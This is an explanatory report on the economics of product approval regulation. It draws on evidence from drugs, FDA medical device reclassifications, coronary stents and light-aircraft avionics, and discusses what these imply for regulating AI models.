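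The finding about ineffective drugs matters because halving the number of new drugs would have been a success if the rules had mainly kept out bad ones. But a comparison of the years before and after 1962 can't separate the law's effect from that of other changes. Thalidomide itself gave companies and doctors a reason to be more careful, and chemists may have been running out of easy discoveries.

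A recent loosening of drug regulation fits Peltzman's view. *Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan, 2021) reports that after the US government lowered barriers to making generic drugs in 2017, many more manufacturers entered the market and prices fell. Mulligan estimates that cheaper entry for generics discourages the development of new drugs, but that consumers gain more than they lose. He also argues that any accounting of the FDA's costs and benefits has to include what patients take while they wait for an approved drug, since they may turn to unsafe or ineffective treatments outside the agency's jurisdiction. Strict approval can therefore lead buyers as well as sellers to use the uncertified channel.

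### Approval as a signal to buyers

The opposing theory is that many products would hardly sell at all without approval, because buyers can't tell the good ones from the bad. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, showed how this can destroy a market. Suppose used cars are worth between $0 and $20,000 to their owners, spread evenly, and each is worth 50% more to a buyer. Every car should be sold. But at a price of $10,000, only owners whose cars are worth less than that will sell. The average car on offer is then worth $5,000 to its owner and $7,500 to a buyer, so nobody pays $10,000. The same is true at every other price, so no cars are sold.

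A minimum standard can help by removing the worst products. Leland showed in 1979 that such standards make people better off in some markets, but that an industry allowed to set its own standard will probably set it too high, because high standards keep out competitors. Metzger, in a working paper for the Federal Trade Commission, agreed that a minimum standard may or may not help, but found that Leland's more general claim, that these markets supply too little quality, fails under different assumptions about suppliers' costs. *Regulation of charlatans in high skill professions* argues that even voluntary certification, which only gives buyers information, reduces competition, and that consumers lose something as a result.

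*Approval Regulation and the Endogenous Provision of Confidence* (Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff, 2009) applies this reasoning to approval. In its model, a company can run up to two trials, with public results, before it submits its product or withdraws it. The company and the regulator disagree only about how good the product has to be, and the regulator's higher standard leads the company to run trials it would otherwise skip. Buyers then face less uncertainty and buy more, even if approval does little to improve the products. The model has only one company and leaves out some of the costs of approval, so it doesn't show that approval is worth having.

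In the worked example, this theory would explain why the approved product earns $60 million and the uncertified one $22 million. A company could publish its own trials instead, but buyers could not easily tell whether it had hidden the results of others.

Both theories have support from the market for coronary stents, the small tubes that hold blocked heart arteries open. Grennan and Town (2020), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, compared sales in Europe and the United States from 2004 to 2013. European rules required evidence that a stent was safe. The FDA also required evidence that it was effective, which often meant a large randomized trial. On average, American doctors could choose from 11 stents and European doctors from 39. Of the stents sold in Europe, 81% were never sold in the United States, but these made up only 23% of the stents European doctors used.

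But the American trials also increased demand. While a stent was in an American trial, European doctors used it more, and more steadily. Stents outside these trials showed neither change. Grennan and Town estimate that Europe would have been 6.4% worse off in this market if American testing had been as light as its own. Part of a trial's value therefore went to people who hadn't paid for it, which is a reason to expect companies to test too little if they can choose. In Grennan and Town's model, the best policy required trials at least 16 months longer than those Europe required, and they could not distinguish American policy from the best one.

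This is good evidence about stents, but it concerns proof of effectiveness rather than safety, because both regions had safety requirements. Approval may also raise sales of a fitness wristband less than sales of a stent, because cardiologists follow trial results closely and most people who buy wristbands don't.

### Rules before harm and liability after it

A government can also let companies sell without permission and make them pay for any harm. Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983) lists four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation: whether companies or regulators know more about the risk, whether a company could pay for the harm, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run.

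Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983) shows how liability weakens when a company has too few assets to pay for the harm it causes, or might not be sued. A company that causes harm h, has assets y and faces a chance q of being sued expects to pay q × min(h, y). Suppose an accident would do $500 million of damage, the company has $50 million, and victims would sue half the time. The company then takes only as much care as it would to prevent a $25 million accident.

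Rules avoid that problem, but the regulator has to know how dangerous each company is. If it can't tell, it has to set one standard for all of them, which will be too strict for some and too lax for others. Shavell found that using both rules and liability is usually best, with a lower standard than the regulator would choose if there were no liability, because the threat of lawsuits pushes the more dangerous companies to do more than the standard requires. If companies have too little money to pay damages or victims rarely sue, liability adds nothing and safety depends entirely on the standard.

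Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, reached a similar conclusion without assuming that companies go bankrupt or escape lawsuits. They considered negligence, where a company pays only if a court decides that it took too little care. The company doesn't know how much care the court will require. If it can predict this fairly well, a little extra care greatly improves its chances in court, so it may take more care than is worthwhile. If it has almost no idea, extra care hardly changes its chances, and it may take too little. Kolstad and colleagues gave genetic engineering as an example of such high uncertainty. A minimum standard can correct the shortfall, though Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in a comment on that paper, showed that the proof needs a mild extra assumption.

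Liability reduces the profit from uncertified sale. In the worked example, $2 million of expected damages on the uncertified product would be enough to make the company seek approval. Approval can also protect a company from lawsuits. Rogers notes that in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that premarket approval blocks many claims under state law. A start-up with few assets gains less from that protection because it could not pay large damages anyway. It also finds the fixed cost of assurance hardest to bear, which gives it a second reason to sell uncertified.

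Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2018), in *Regulation with Experimentation*, argue that the right mix of approval and liability depends on how much of a product's benefit its maker can turn into profit. A vaccine also protects people who never buy it, so its maker captures only part of the benefit, and heavy liability might deter the company from developing it. For such products, they favor approval with a lenient standard and little or no liability. Where the company captures nearly all the benefit, they favor more liability. They say that practice fits this pattern: lawsuits matter most for ordinary products, approval matters most for drugs, and aircraft fall in between, with what they call lenient certification. But this doesn't show that regulators are right to be lenient. Their example of quick certification is the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

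### How strict an approval standard should be

The worked example treats F as fixed, but F depends on how much evidence the regulator requires. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) models a company that pays for research and a regulator that decides when the results are good enough. Each new result raises or lowers the probability that the product is good. The company applies for approval once that probability reaches the regulator's standard, and gives up if it falls too low to justify the cost of more research.

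Suppose that approving a good product is a gain of 1 for the regulator and approving a bad one is a loss of 4. The regulator breaks even on approval when the product has an 80% chance of being good. It would like to be surer than that, since the company pays for the research. But if the regulator insists on 95%, the company expects to spend more before getting an answer, so it gives up sooner when early results disappoint. A stricter standard therefore lets through fewer bad products but causes companies to abandon more good ones.

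A regulator can do better by committing to a standard before the research starts. Otherwise, once a company has paid for its trials, the regulator is tempted to ask for another. Companies anticipate this and do less research. In the model, a regulator that can commit chooses a more lenient standard than it would otherwise end up with, and both it and the company gain.

Henry and Ottaviani also compared this arrangement with one that gives the company more power, letting it make a single take-it-or-leave-it application that the regulator approves if the product at least breaks even. The strict regulator would be better for society if research were free and delay harmless, but the company-led arrangement is better when research is expensive enough or delay harmful enough, because companies abandon fewer good products under it.

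This is a reason for lighter approval of products that are expensive to test, but it depends on what the model includes. In the basic model, society's welfare is the company's payoff plus the regulator's. If the regulator considers only patients and the product also harms bystanders, the standard that maximizes welfare in the model will be too low. The model also treats an abandoned product as worth nothing to the company, but a company that could sell it uncertified would give up on approval even sooner.

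A regulator can revisit its decision after approving a system. *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2024) considers activities whose effects become clear only after they begin and that are costly to undo. It identifies conditions under which a regulator should promise not to reopen its decision. Such a promise raises the developer's Rc because it removes the risk of losing access to the market after paying to enter it.

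### Telling avoidance from other causes

A company that never applies for approval may say the process costs too much. It may also have found that few people want the product, or that the product doesn't work well enough to pass. In the formula, a costly process is a high F, weak demand is a low Rc, and a poor chance of passing is a low p. All three reduce the value of certified sale, so we can tell them apart only by seeing what happens in other circumstances.

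| Observation | If assurance cost is the obstacle | If demand is weak | If the technology is immature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval becomes cheaper and nothing else changes | Applications rise | Little change | Little change |
| A near-identical product is on sale uncertified | It sells well | It sells poorly | Users find that it works badly |
| Another country has lighter rules | The product is on sale there | Few buyers there either, if tastes are similar | The product is absent or performs badly |
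| The product's test results improve | Little change | Little change | Applications rise |

The test in the first row is the strongest because it changes the cost without changing the product. The FDA comes close to running this test when it moves a device type to a lower class. Rogers compared device types that had been moved with similar ones whose rules stayed the same, and found that innovation increased after the change. He left out cases in which a company had petitioned for the change. Companies are most likely to petition when they already have a product ready, so a later rise in applications would be weak evidence that cheaper approval encouraged innovation. The comparison could still mislead if the FDA relaxes its rules just as a technology matures. If applications were already rising faster than those for similar devices before the change, cheaper approval may not be the cause.

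Comparisons between countries are less conclusive. A stent that European surgeons implant every day is evidently mature enough to sell, but its absence from the United States could reflect either the cost of American trials or weak demand there. Grennan and Town found that companies took a stent into American trials when they expected it to earn more in the United States. This supports the choice model but doesn't separate the effect of trial costs from that of demand.

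The evidence that an approval requirement affects deployment is stronger when a company sells the same device everywhere and switches off one function only where that function needs approval, because the company has already built the function and found buyers for it. The company's own explanation is weaker evidence, since blaming the regulator is more comfortable than admitting that the product failed.

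Often no single cause keeps a product off the market. If a product's expected profit before assurance costs is $23 million and assurance costs $24 million, either slightly cheaper approval or slightly more demand would bring it to market. Lowering the cost of assurance therefore shows how many products were close to worthwhile, but gives little information about those that were far from it.

Even when applications for certification clearly rise, a regulator that receives only those applications can't tell whether the products are new or were previously sold uncertified. It would also need sales figures for uncertified products.

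## What happened when medical device approval became cheaper

The FDA has moved hundreds of types of medical device to a lower class, which made approval cheaper or unnecessary, while similar types stayed under the old rules. Rogers collected the reclassifications from 1980 to 2015 and linked them to patents, FDA submissions, insurance claims and injury reports. His study, last revised in December 2025, is the best evidence on whether the cost of approval keeps products off the market.

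When a device type moved from Class III to Class II, as daily-wear soft contact lenses and spinal fusion implants did, companies could use the 510(k) route instead of premarket approval. When a type moved from Class II to Class I, as hospital beds and ventilator tubing did, companies no longer needed an FDA decision before selling.

### How Rogers measured the effect

Patents on medical devices were rising anyway, so Rogers used a method called difference-in-differences, which takes the change in patents on reclassified devices and subtracts the change for similar devices whose rules stayed the same. For example, if patents filed on a reclassified device type rose from 8 to 25 a year while those on a similar type rose from 8 to 13, the estimated effect would be 17 minus 5, or 12 patents a year.

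The FDA made its changes in different years. If all the data were pooled, a device type that moved in 1994 and was still responding to the change could serve as the baseline for one that moved in 2002. To avoid this, Rogers built a separate dataset for each change, with its own comparison devices, then stacked the datasets to get a single estimate.

He used three sets of comparison devices. His preferred set matches each reclassified device type with two types that the FDA never moved and that had similar figures over the previous five years. The second set contains devices with a similar medical purpose. For example, daily-wear contact lenses are compared with extended-wear lenses, which stayed in Class III. The third set contains types that the FDA moved only after the period he studied.

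The FDA is unlikely to have timed its changes to match technologies that were starting to grow quickly, because the timing was mostly bureaucratic. The agency took ten years to announce the contact lens change because the key evidence was in companies' confidential applications. It reclassified vascular grafts after a 1997 law required it to settle the status of old device types, and it reclassified a blood test for the drug tacrolimus because a company had petitioned about a similar test. In 1996 it chose which Class II devices to release using an undisclosed cutoff based on past injuries. Companies could hardly have planned around such dates. Patenting had also followed similar trends in the reclassified and comparison device types over the previous decade.

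Although the timing of the downgrades was near-random, the FDA picked device types it considered safe for their class. Matthew Fiedler of the Brookings Institution pointed out in *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*, a response to an earlier version of the study, that the downgraded Class III devices looked very different from the rest of Class III. The results therefore apply to devices the FDA was already inclined to trust.

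The table gives the main estimates from the preferred comparison. "Uncertain" marks those that are not statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Per device type per year | Class III to II: before | Class III to II: effect | Class II to I: before | Class II to I: effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patents filed | 8.3 | +11.6 | 16.5 | +10.4 (uncertain) |
| New devices submitted to the FDA | 0.95 | +3.0 | No data | No data |
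| Companies making their first FDA submission | 0.07 | +0.42 | No data | No data |
| Companies new to patenting | 3.9 | +6.4 | 7.5 | +5.4 |
| Reported hospitalizations | 0.25 | +3.0 | 0.14 | −1.8 |
| Reported deaths | 0.08 | +0.9 (uncertain) | 0.21 | −0.4 (uncertain) |

### From Class III to Class II

Rogers studied 12 device types that the FDA moved from Class III to Class II on its own initiative. He estimates that patents and submissions rose by 140% to 315%, depending on the measure and the comparison group, and that new entrants rose by 600%. The 600% rise was from a very low base, since companies new to the FDA submitted a device of a given type about once every 14 years before the change and about once every two years afterwards.

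Submissions jumped immediately, while patents rose over several years. Since new inventions take time, many of the early submissions were probably devices that companies had already developed, or were already selling in Europe, but had not thought worth taking through premarket approval. The choice model predicts this when a high assurance cost keeps products off the market. The devices were unlikely to have been on sale lawfully without certification in the United States, because Class III devices had no such market there.

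Other inventors cited the new patents two to three times as often as earlier ones, and judging by stock prices, the new patents were worth about twice as much. Some of them covered related products rather than the devices themselves. When Rogers used a language model to screen out patents that did not describe a device, the increase in patenting was about two-thirds as large.

Rogers reports no consistent, statistically significant change in serious adverse events (deaths, hospitalizations and other grave harm). That doesn't establish that patients were as safe as before. Reported hospitalizations rose by about three a year per device type in the preferred comparison, and with an alternative statistical method he finds a significant rise of similar size against all three comparison groups. The rise may only reflect more people using the devices, but he could match just three of the 12 types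 to counts of medical procedures, too few to calculate injuries per use.

His own cost-benefit calculation allows for about one extra death a year per device type, with a range from slightly fewer deaths to 2.4 more. He values each death at $10 million and the new patents at $32 million a year, so the benefits of the change still exceed the costs. Fiedler questioned the $32 million figure, which assumes that 20% of a patent's market value is a gain to society and the rest is profit taken from competitors. It is also unclear how the figure accounts for the cost of the research.

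### From Class II to Class I

Ending premarket review for Class II devices had a smaller effect on innovation. The number of companies new to patenting rose by 72%. Patents rose by about 62%, but in the preferred comparison this increase could be due to chance.

Rogers reports that prices fell 32% for outpatient procedures that used the deregulated devices, but the underlying estimate is 0.32 on a logarithmic scale, or about 27%. That estimate covers 15 device types, which a language model matched to procedures. When professional medical coders did the matching, the drop was about 13%. Prices for devices that moved from Class III to Class II did not clearly change. Those devices still needed clearance, and they differed more from one another, so it was harder for buyers to switch to the cheapest.

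More surprisingly, reported harm fell after the FDA stopped reviewing these devices. Rogers estimates that hospitalizations were 61% to 71% lower than they would otherwise have been, and deaths perhaps 40% to 70% lower. The share of device types with at least one new patent mentioning safety in a given year roughly doubled.

Most of the estimated fall of 1.8 reported hospitalizations a year reflects a rise among the comparison devices that the deregulated types did not share. The deregulated types had averaged only 0.14 a year, so their own reports could not have fallen by more than that. The FDA's public database began to include manufacturers' reports in 1996, the year of the first large batch of deregulation. Fiedler warned that this change alone might have made the two groups' reports grow at different rates.

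Rogers accepts that the change probably enlarged his estimates, but gives several reasons to think that harm really fell. Serious reports from people other than manufacturers also declined. Dividing injuries by the number of procedures, where he had the data, slightly strengthened the result. Recalls of the deregulated devices eventually fell to about half the comparison group's level, but the difference appeared only about seven years after the change, and there are no recall data from before the change. Cunningham and Kao (2024) describe another gap in the public database, a separate set of device injury reports that the FDA did not disclose until June 2019.

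Ending review of these devices probably did no large, visible harm. There is weaker evidence that it made them safer.

### Lost legal protection

If deregulation did improve safety, lawsuits may be the reason. In the 1990s, American courts often accepted a 510(k) clearance as a defense against injury claims. A company lost that defense when its device moved to Class I, so it had more to gain from preventing injuries. Companies whose devices moved from Class III to Class II kept the defense, and their devices' safety record did not improve.

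Rogers tested this explanation by comparing companies of different sizes. If lawsuits matter, Shavell's theory implies that they should have less influence on companies with few assets. Among publicly traded companies, the largest became more than 150% more likely to patent a safety improvement after deregulation. Smaller ones responded less, and serious injuries involving their devices fell less.

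He also looked at a later round of deregulation in 2015, when the FDA ended premarket review for more than 200 Class II device types. Most of these had already lost their protection from lawsuits, so if liability had caused the earlier improvement, safety should not have improved this time, and it did not. Serious injuries stayed about level, as did recalls for up to eight years. The number of new companies patenting devices of these types nearly doubled within two years.

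This result supports the liability explanation, but it would look the same if the improvement in the 1990s had come from the change in injury reporting. Another complication is that the Supreme Court weakened the defense for Class II devices generally in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), so some companies would have faced more lawsuits even if the FDA had changed nothing.

The 2015 round is useful evidence whatever caused the earlier fall in injuries. The FDA stopped reviewing devices it understood well, many more companies entered the market, and the data show no increase in harm.

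### Product maturity

The other explanation is that the devices were mature. Nobody knows all the ways a new device can fail, and a trial before sale may reveal some of them. Once a type of device has been in use for decades, engineers have written standards that cover its known failures, so another trial adds less information.

Rogers measured each device type's age at reclassification, counting from its first clinical study, patent or FDA submission. Spinal fusion implants, which date from 1953 and moved to Class II in 2007, were 54 years old. He then compared age with the change in the share of injury reports that were serious. Using a share rather than a count reduces the risk of mistaking wider use for greater danger.

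Device types that were older when they moved to a lower class did better. On his fitted line for moves from Class III to Class II, serious cases as a share of all reports did not change for types that moved at about 30 years old. Each decade younger added about five percentage points to the change, so the share would have risen by about ten points for a type that moved at age ten. For moves from Class II to Class I, the fitted change was zero at about 63 years.

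The general pattern is more credible than the exact thresholds. The 30-year figure comes from 25 device types, some of which moved because companies petitioned. The 63-year figure comes from 293 types, but its slope is barely distinguishable from zero. Rogers notes that more than 80% of today's Class III types are over 30 years old and suggests that many could move to a lower class, but age alone doesn't show this, since the FDA may have left an old device in Class III because it is still dangerous.

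Among devices that moved from Class III to Class II, the youngest types had the largest increase in patents. Cheaper approval therefore encouraged innovation most in these types, where it also carried the most risk.

### Small companies and the cost of going first

Small and inexperienced companies responded most to cheaper approval. Rogers ranked companies' experience by how long they had previously spent waiting for FDA decisions. After devices moved to Class II, submissions from the least experienced quarter rose by about 850%, compared with about 50% for the most experienced quarter. Patents rose most among the companies with the fewest assets. Only one of the 20 new spinal implant makers that Rogers checked was a subsidiary, so these were not simply large companies under new names.

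Cheaper approval therefore attracted the companies least able to pay for harm. Rogers suggests requiring companies below a certain size to carry liability insurance. An insurer that must pay for injuries has a reason to charge careless companies more or refuse to cover them.

Being first with a new type of device is also expensive. Stern's *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* found that the first high-risk device of a new type waits 34%, or 7.2 months, longer for approval than the next one. She estimated that this delay costs at least 7% of the total cost of bringing such a device to market. New drugs show no such penalty. An earlier version of the work, in *Essays in the Economics of Health Care* (Stern, 2014), cites research that found the first drug in a market waited about a week less than the second.

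The history of implantable defibrillators, which correct dangerous heart rhythms, suggests that the FDA takes extra time over the first device in a product category even when it already understands the technology. The agency approved the first defibrillator of this kind in 1984. From 1997 it put some newer models into new product categories because of design changes, such as a second electrode in the heart. The first device in each new category still waited longer for approval, although the FDA had known the basic technology for more than a decade. In Stern's data, which covered 1977 to 2007, technological novelty explained little of the delay once she accounted for whether a device was the first in its category.

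Uncertainty about the application seems to matter more. The first company has to find out which tests the FDA wants and how to present them, and its competitors can then do the same. Approval times fell after the FDA published objective guidelines for a device type.

Small companies were less likely to be the first to introduce an entirely new kind of device. According to the Smith School of Business's *Counting the Costs and Opportunities of Medical Tech Regulation*, Stern found that the share of financially constrained companies was 25% to 52% lower among pioneers than among the companies that followed. This fits the idea that the approval delay deters small companies, but they may also lack the money to develop one.

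### What longer trials told cardiologists

Rogers's study measures what companies do when approval becomes cheaper, but his cost-benefit calculation assigns no value to the evidence that approval produces about whether a device works. Grennan and Town's comparison of the European and American markets for coronary stents helps to show what that evidence is worth.

The American rules produced much more evidence. Before a stent went on sale in the United States, the median product had completed two published trials with 1,313 patients over 28 months. In Europe, only 20% of stents had a published trial, and for those the median was one trial with 280 patients over 19 months. American patients waited longer as a result. Stents that reached both markets arrived in the United States an average of 10 months later, or 17 months for the more advanced ones that release a drug. In a typical month, about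 half the stents European doctors implanted were not yet available to American doctors.

European doctors seemed to be learning from American stent trials, as their use of the stents being tested became steadier. In data from 416 European hospitals, the variation in these stents' market shares fell by more than half over two years, compared with about 15% for other stents. There was no sign of such learning with angioplasty balloons, which faced similar rules in both regions.

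A stent called CoStar had looked promising in small early studies, and Johnson & Johnson bought it before running the large trial the FDA required. In that trial, CoStar worked less well than existing stents, and its European sales collapsed. Without the FDA's requirement, European doctors might have kept using it.

Doctors learned almost nothing from ordinary use, because nobody systematically recorded which stent each patient had received and what happened afterwards. Grennan and Town estimate that if evidence collected after approval were as informative as a trial and cost nothing extra, regulators could allow stents onto the market sooner, and the total benefit to patients and companies would rise by 15% to 18%. With the tracking that existed, they estimate that Europe would have gained 3% to 7% by requiring more testing before sale.

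They also found that the best trial length is shorter when trials are expensive and longer when existing products are already good, since patients then lose less by waiting. Their model does not count inventions that companies never begin because they expect approval to cost too much, one of the effects Rogers found.

The two studies are compatible because testing before sale is more valuable when buyers have more to learn about a product. Stent designs were changing quickly and doctors did not know which worked best, whereas hospitals had decades of experience with adjustable beds.

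However, a longer approval process does not always mean more evidence. Europe has since tightened its device rules, and *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* uses an industry survey to put the median time from application to certificate at 19 to 22 months. A substantial part of that time went on preliminary checks and issuing the certificate rather than on technical assessment.

### From old devices to new AI systems

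Cheaper approval would probably increase market entry in AI, as it did in medical devices, though probably not by the same amount. Approval costs are more likely to deter smaller companies that build products on frontier models than the companies that train those models, which can usually afford a review. The smaller companies resemble the inexperienced device makers that responded most in Rogers's data.

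His safety findings are a poor guide to frontier models because they come from devices that the FDA had monitored for years and judged safe enough for lighter rules. ChatGPT has been on the market for only four years. The 30-year threshold should not be taken literally for software, because a popular chatbot gets more use in a week than many implants do in a decade. But the experience with stents shows that people learn little about a product's safety from its use unless someone links the product to what happened to its users.

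Experience also carries over less well from one AI model to the next. A type of contact lens that has been sold for thirty years can scratch or infect an eye in much the same way as when it was new. A new AI model may do things its predecessor could not, such as finding security flaws in software, so it can cause harm that nobody had reason to look for before. But experience could accumulate with a narrow AI product that rarely changes, such as a program that measures bone density from X-rays, as it does with a device.

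Liability alone is unlikely to fill the gap. According to Rogers, it worked best for large companies whose products caused injuries that patients could trace to the product and for which courts could set damages. Some harms from AI would be hard to trace to a particular model, and damages for the worst harms could exceed any developer's assets.

Stern's result on published guidelines is easier to apply to AI, because it concerns how clearly a regulator states its requirements. A regulator that does not yet know every way a model can fail can still specify which tests it expects and what a complete application contains. That would make it less costly to be the first to seek approval, while requiring the same evidence.

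## Light aircraft and the market for uncertified avionics

Light aircraft avionics are sold in certified and uncertified versions, often by the same manufacturer, and the prices are public. We can therefore observe what happens when buyers can choose between the two, which Rogers could not.

### Why homebuilders can choose their own instruments

The FAA counts an aircraft as amateur-built if people built most of it for their own education or recreation. Most builders now start from a commercial kit, according to *The Safety of Experimental Amateur-Built Aircraft* (2012), a study by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates crashes. The FAA inspects the finished aircraft but doesn't approve the design. In return, the owner must put a new aircraft through a period of test flying, often 25 to 40 hours, and may not carry paying passengers in it.

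A factory-built Cessna 172 has an approved design that includes its instruments. Installing a new kind of flight display changes that design, which usually requires a supplemental type certificate (STC), the FAA's approval of a particular modification to particular aircraft models. A homebuilt aircraft has no approved design, so its builder can install almost any display or autopilot. The main exceptions are items that other people rely on. For example, a transponder, which tells air traffic controllers where an aircraft is, must meet the FAA's performance standards in both kinds of aircraft.

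### The same display at two prices

Garmin's G5 is a small electronic instrument that shows whether an aircraft is level, turning or climbing. Garmin introduced it in 2016 for experimental and light-sport aircraft and later offered it for certified ones, as Trescott reports in *Low Cost, Garmin G5 Electronic Flight Instrument*. The experimental version started at $1,200, according to Aviation Consumer's *Garmin G5 EFIS*, and the version for certified aircraft started at $2,149, according to the homebuilders' magazine Kitplanes. The supplier Aircraft Spruce lists the two under different part numbers on its *Garmin G5* page and tells customers that the experimental version is only for homebuilts.

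Dynon, which built its business supplying homebuilders, promised by contrast to charge the same for its SkyView HDX touchscreen hardware in both markets and to sell the STC separately, according to *Dynon to certify SkyView HDX*, from AOPA, the main American association of aircraft owners. By July 2019 the cheapest configuration cost $7,630 and the STC $2,000, according to General Aviation News' *Dynon SkyView glass panel approved for more than 600 aircraft models* (2019).

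| Product | Experimental | Certified | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garmin G5, starting prices | $1,200 | $2,149 | $949 (79%) |
| Garmin G5, one dealer's later listings | $1,755 | $2,825 and up | $1,070 (61%) |
| Dynon SkyView HDX, cheapest configuration | $7,630, if Dynon kept its promise | $9,630 with the STC | $2,000 (26%) |

The dealer's prices come from two undated eshop.aero pages, *Garmin G5 EFIS Experimental Unit Only* and *G5 Electronic Flight Instrument for Certificated Aircraft*. The two packages may differ in ways other than certification.

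Certification accounts for only part of the $949 price difference between the certified and uncertified G5. The certified package included a four-hour backup battery, which homebuilders bought separately. Garmin also sold the certified version through authorized dealers, who expect a margin and provide support. Some of the rest may cover the risk of lawsuits. Garmin may also have charged more because Cessna owners had fewer legal alternatives. That markup would result from the approval requirement, but it would be extra profit for Garmin, not an assurance cost.

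Dynon's prices are more informative because they list the approval separately from the hardware. AOPA reports that certified avionics commonly cost twice as much as experimental versions. Dynon planned to sell in the certified market without charging more for the hardware, though it would face the same exposure to lawsuits and the same need to support customers. Its STC added about a quarter to the price of the cheapest system and an eighth to that of a $16,000 one. This suggests that approval alone doesn't explain a doubling of the price, at least for a company that already makes the product in quantity.

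The $2,000 is the price Dynon charged, which may be more or less than its costs. If an approval project cost $2 million, Dynon would need 1,000 buyers to recover it from STC sales. It might accept less to enter the certified market, since homebuilts make up only about a tenth of the American general aviation fleet (roughly, all civil aircraft outside the airlines). The price also excludes installation. Homebuilders can do the wiring themselves. For certified aircraft, Kitplanes reported that Dynon would offer installation through its own center and a network of approved installers.

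Owners of certified aircraft also waited longer for new displays. Dynon unveiled the HDX for experimental and light-sport aircraft in July 2016, according to AviationPros' *Dynon Avionics Announces SkyView HDX, Price Reduction to Existing Systems, and More* (2016). Approval for most of the nearly 600 certified models on its list came three years later. In the meantime, many of those owners flew with the mechanical instruments already in their panels. For safety, the relevant comparison is between an uncertified display and those instruments. The display may be more reliable than a gyroscope from 1975 even if it has been checked less thoroughly than a certified one.

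The delay was probably not due to weak demand or immature technology. Flying reported that Dynon products were already in more than 20,000 aircraft, mostly homebuilts, and that visitors to the company's stand had asked for an economical way to put the HDX in certified airplanes. Dynon sold to the uncertified market first, and the revenue and years of experience with its products helped it to pursue certification for the larger market.

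### The FAA's attempts to narrow the gap

A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle, and an angle-of-attack indicator shows the pilot how close the wing is to stalling. The FAA does not require small aircraft to have one. It simplified design approval for these indicators in 2014 and extended the approach to other equipment in 2016, according to an FAA announcement reproduced by HeliHub (2016).

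The FAA's *Approval of Non-Required Safety Enhancing Equipment (NORSEE)* (2016) applies to equipment that no regulation requires and that should measurably improve safety. If the equipment is a minor change to the aircraft and its failure would have only minor consequences, the manufacturer can get the design and production approved through a simpler process. Examples include traffic warnings and some attitude indicators. The approval does not cover installation, so an owner may still need a supplemental type certificate (STC) for a major modification, according to AVweb's *FAA Eases Safety Gear Approvals*.

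In its comments on the draft policy, AOPA argued that easier approval could reduce loss-of-control accidents, which account for 40% of fatal accidents in general aviation. That figure doesn't measure how many crashes the equipment prevents. There is also little evidence of adoption. Croft's *Seeing NORSEE Benefits* describes the first NORSEE product from Rosen, a well-known maker of aircraft sun visors. The product, a visor for the Piper Navajo, went on display three years after the policy began.

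There seems to be no good measurement of how much NORSEE lowered prices, how many owners bought equipment because of it, or whether that equipment reduced crashes. Comparing the crash rates of aircraft with and without an angle-of-attack indicator would not answer the last question, because owners who pay for optional safety equipment may also be more careful pilots.

In 2017 the FAA rewrote Part 23, the design rules for small airplanes. The new version replaces many detailed specifications with required results, and manufacturers can use FAA-accepted industry standards to show that a design achieves them. Supporters hoped for twice the safety at half the cost. The FAA's *Performance-Based Aircraft Certification Takes Off!* (2019) credited such standards with helping to start a new era of innovation and safety, but there seems to be no good measurement of the rewrite's effect on prices or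 accidents. The new rules mainly affect new designs, and much of the fleet is decades old. The rewrite also came as NORSEE was making equipment easier to approve and displays were getting cheaper, so an improvement in safety after 2017 could have several causes.

The Modernization of Special Airworthiness Certification (MOSAIC) rule, published in July 2025, expands the light-sport category, which lies between homebuilts and fully certified aircraft. The manufacturer of a light-sport aircraft self-certifies it by declaring that the design meets industry standards accepted by the FAA. The old rules limited these aircraft to two seats and, for most airplanes, 1,320 pounds. MOSAIC removes the weight limit and allows airplanes with four seats, as DLA Piper's *FAA issues final MOSAIC rule* (2025) explains.

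One aim of the FAA's *Modernization of Special Airworthiness Certification (MOSAIC)* rule is to attract people away from amateur-built aircraft. The rule presents light-sport aircraft as a more attractive alternative to categories with less safety oversight. The trade association AEA quotes the government's description of the rule as "expanding a safe alternative to experimental, amateur-built aircraft".

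The effect on safety depends on what buyers of light-sport airplanes would otherwise have chosen. They get more assurance than they would from building a kit, but less than from a fully certified airplane. It is too early to count how many buyers have switched from each. According to the FAA, the changes to pilot rules took effect in October 2025, but the changes to aircraft certification took effect only on July 24, 2026.

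### Do homebuilts crash more often?

In 2010, homebuilt aircraft had 21.17 accidents per 100,000 flight hours, compared with 9.49 for other general aviation aircraft, according to NTSB figures reported in Plane & Pilot's *Amateur-Built Safety*. Homebuilts had 5.27 fatal accidents per 100,000 hours, and the other aircraft had fewer than two.

The gap is smaller per aircraft than per flight hour, probably because the average homebuilt flies less. The NTSB found that homebuilts made up nearly 10% of the fleet in 2011 and had about 15% of the accidents, which is about 1.6 times as many per aircraft as the rest of the fleet. The per-hour ratio the year before was 2.2. Kitplanes' *Homebuilt Aircraft Safety 1998-2008* drew on almost 2,000 homebuilt accidents and described the rates as "comparable to the certified fleets". Part of the disagreement may come from whether accidents are counted per hour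 or per aircraft.

Australian figures show a wider gap. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Amateur-built aircraft Part 2* compared homebuilts with similar factory-built aircraft on similar flights from 1988 to 2010. The homebuilts had three times the accident rate and more than five times the rate of fatal and serious-injury accidents.

A lack of overall flying experience is not the main explanation. In the Australian data, homebuilt pilots who had accidents had more total experience than their counterparts in factory-built aircraft, but less experience in the type they were flying. American homebuilt pilots also had at least as much total experience as other pilots. The NTSB found that many accidents happened soon after a used homebuilt changed hands. Of the 224 accidents it studied from 2011, 14 happened on the new owner's first flight in the aircraft.

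Workmanship matters too. More than half of the Australian homebuilt accidents began with a mechanical problem, usually a complete or partial engine failure, and these problems remained more common than in factory-built aircraft even after the test period. Owners also make the first test flights of their homebuilts, whereas a factory's test pilots fly a certified aircraft before the customer receives it.

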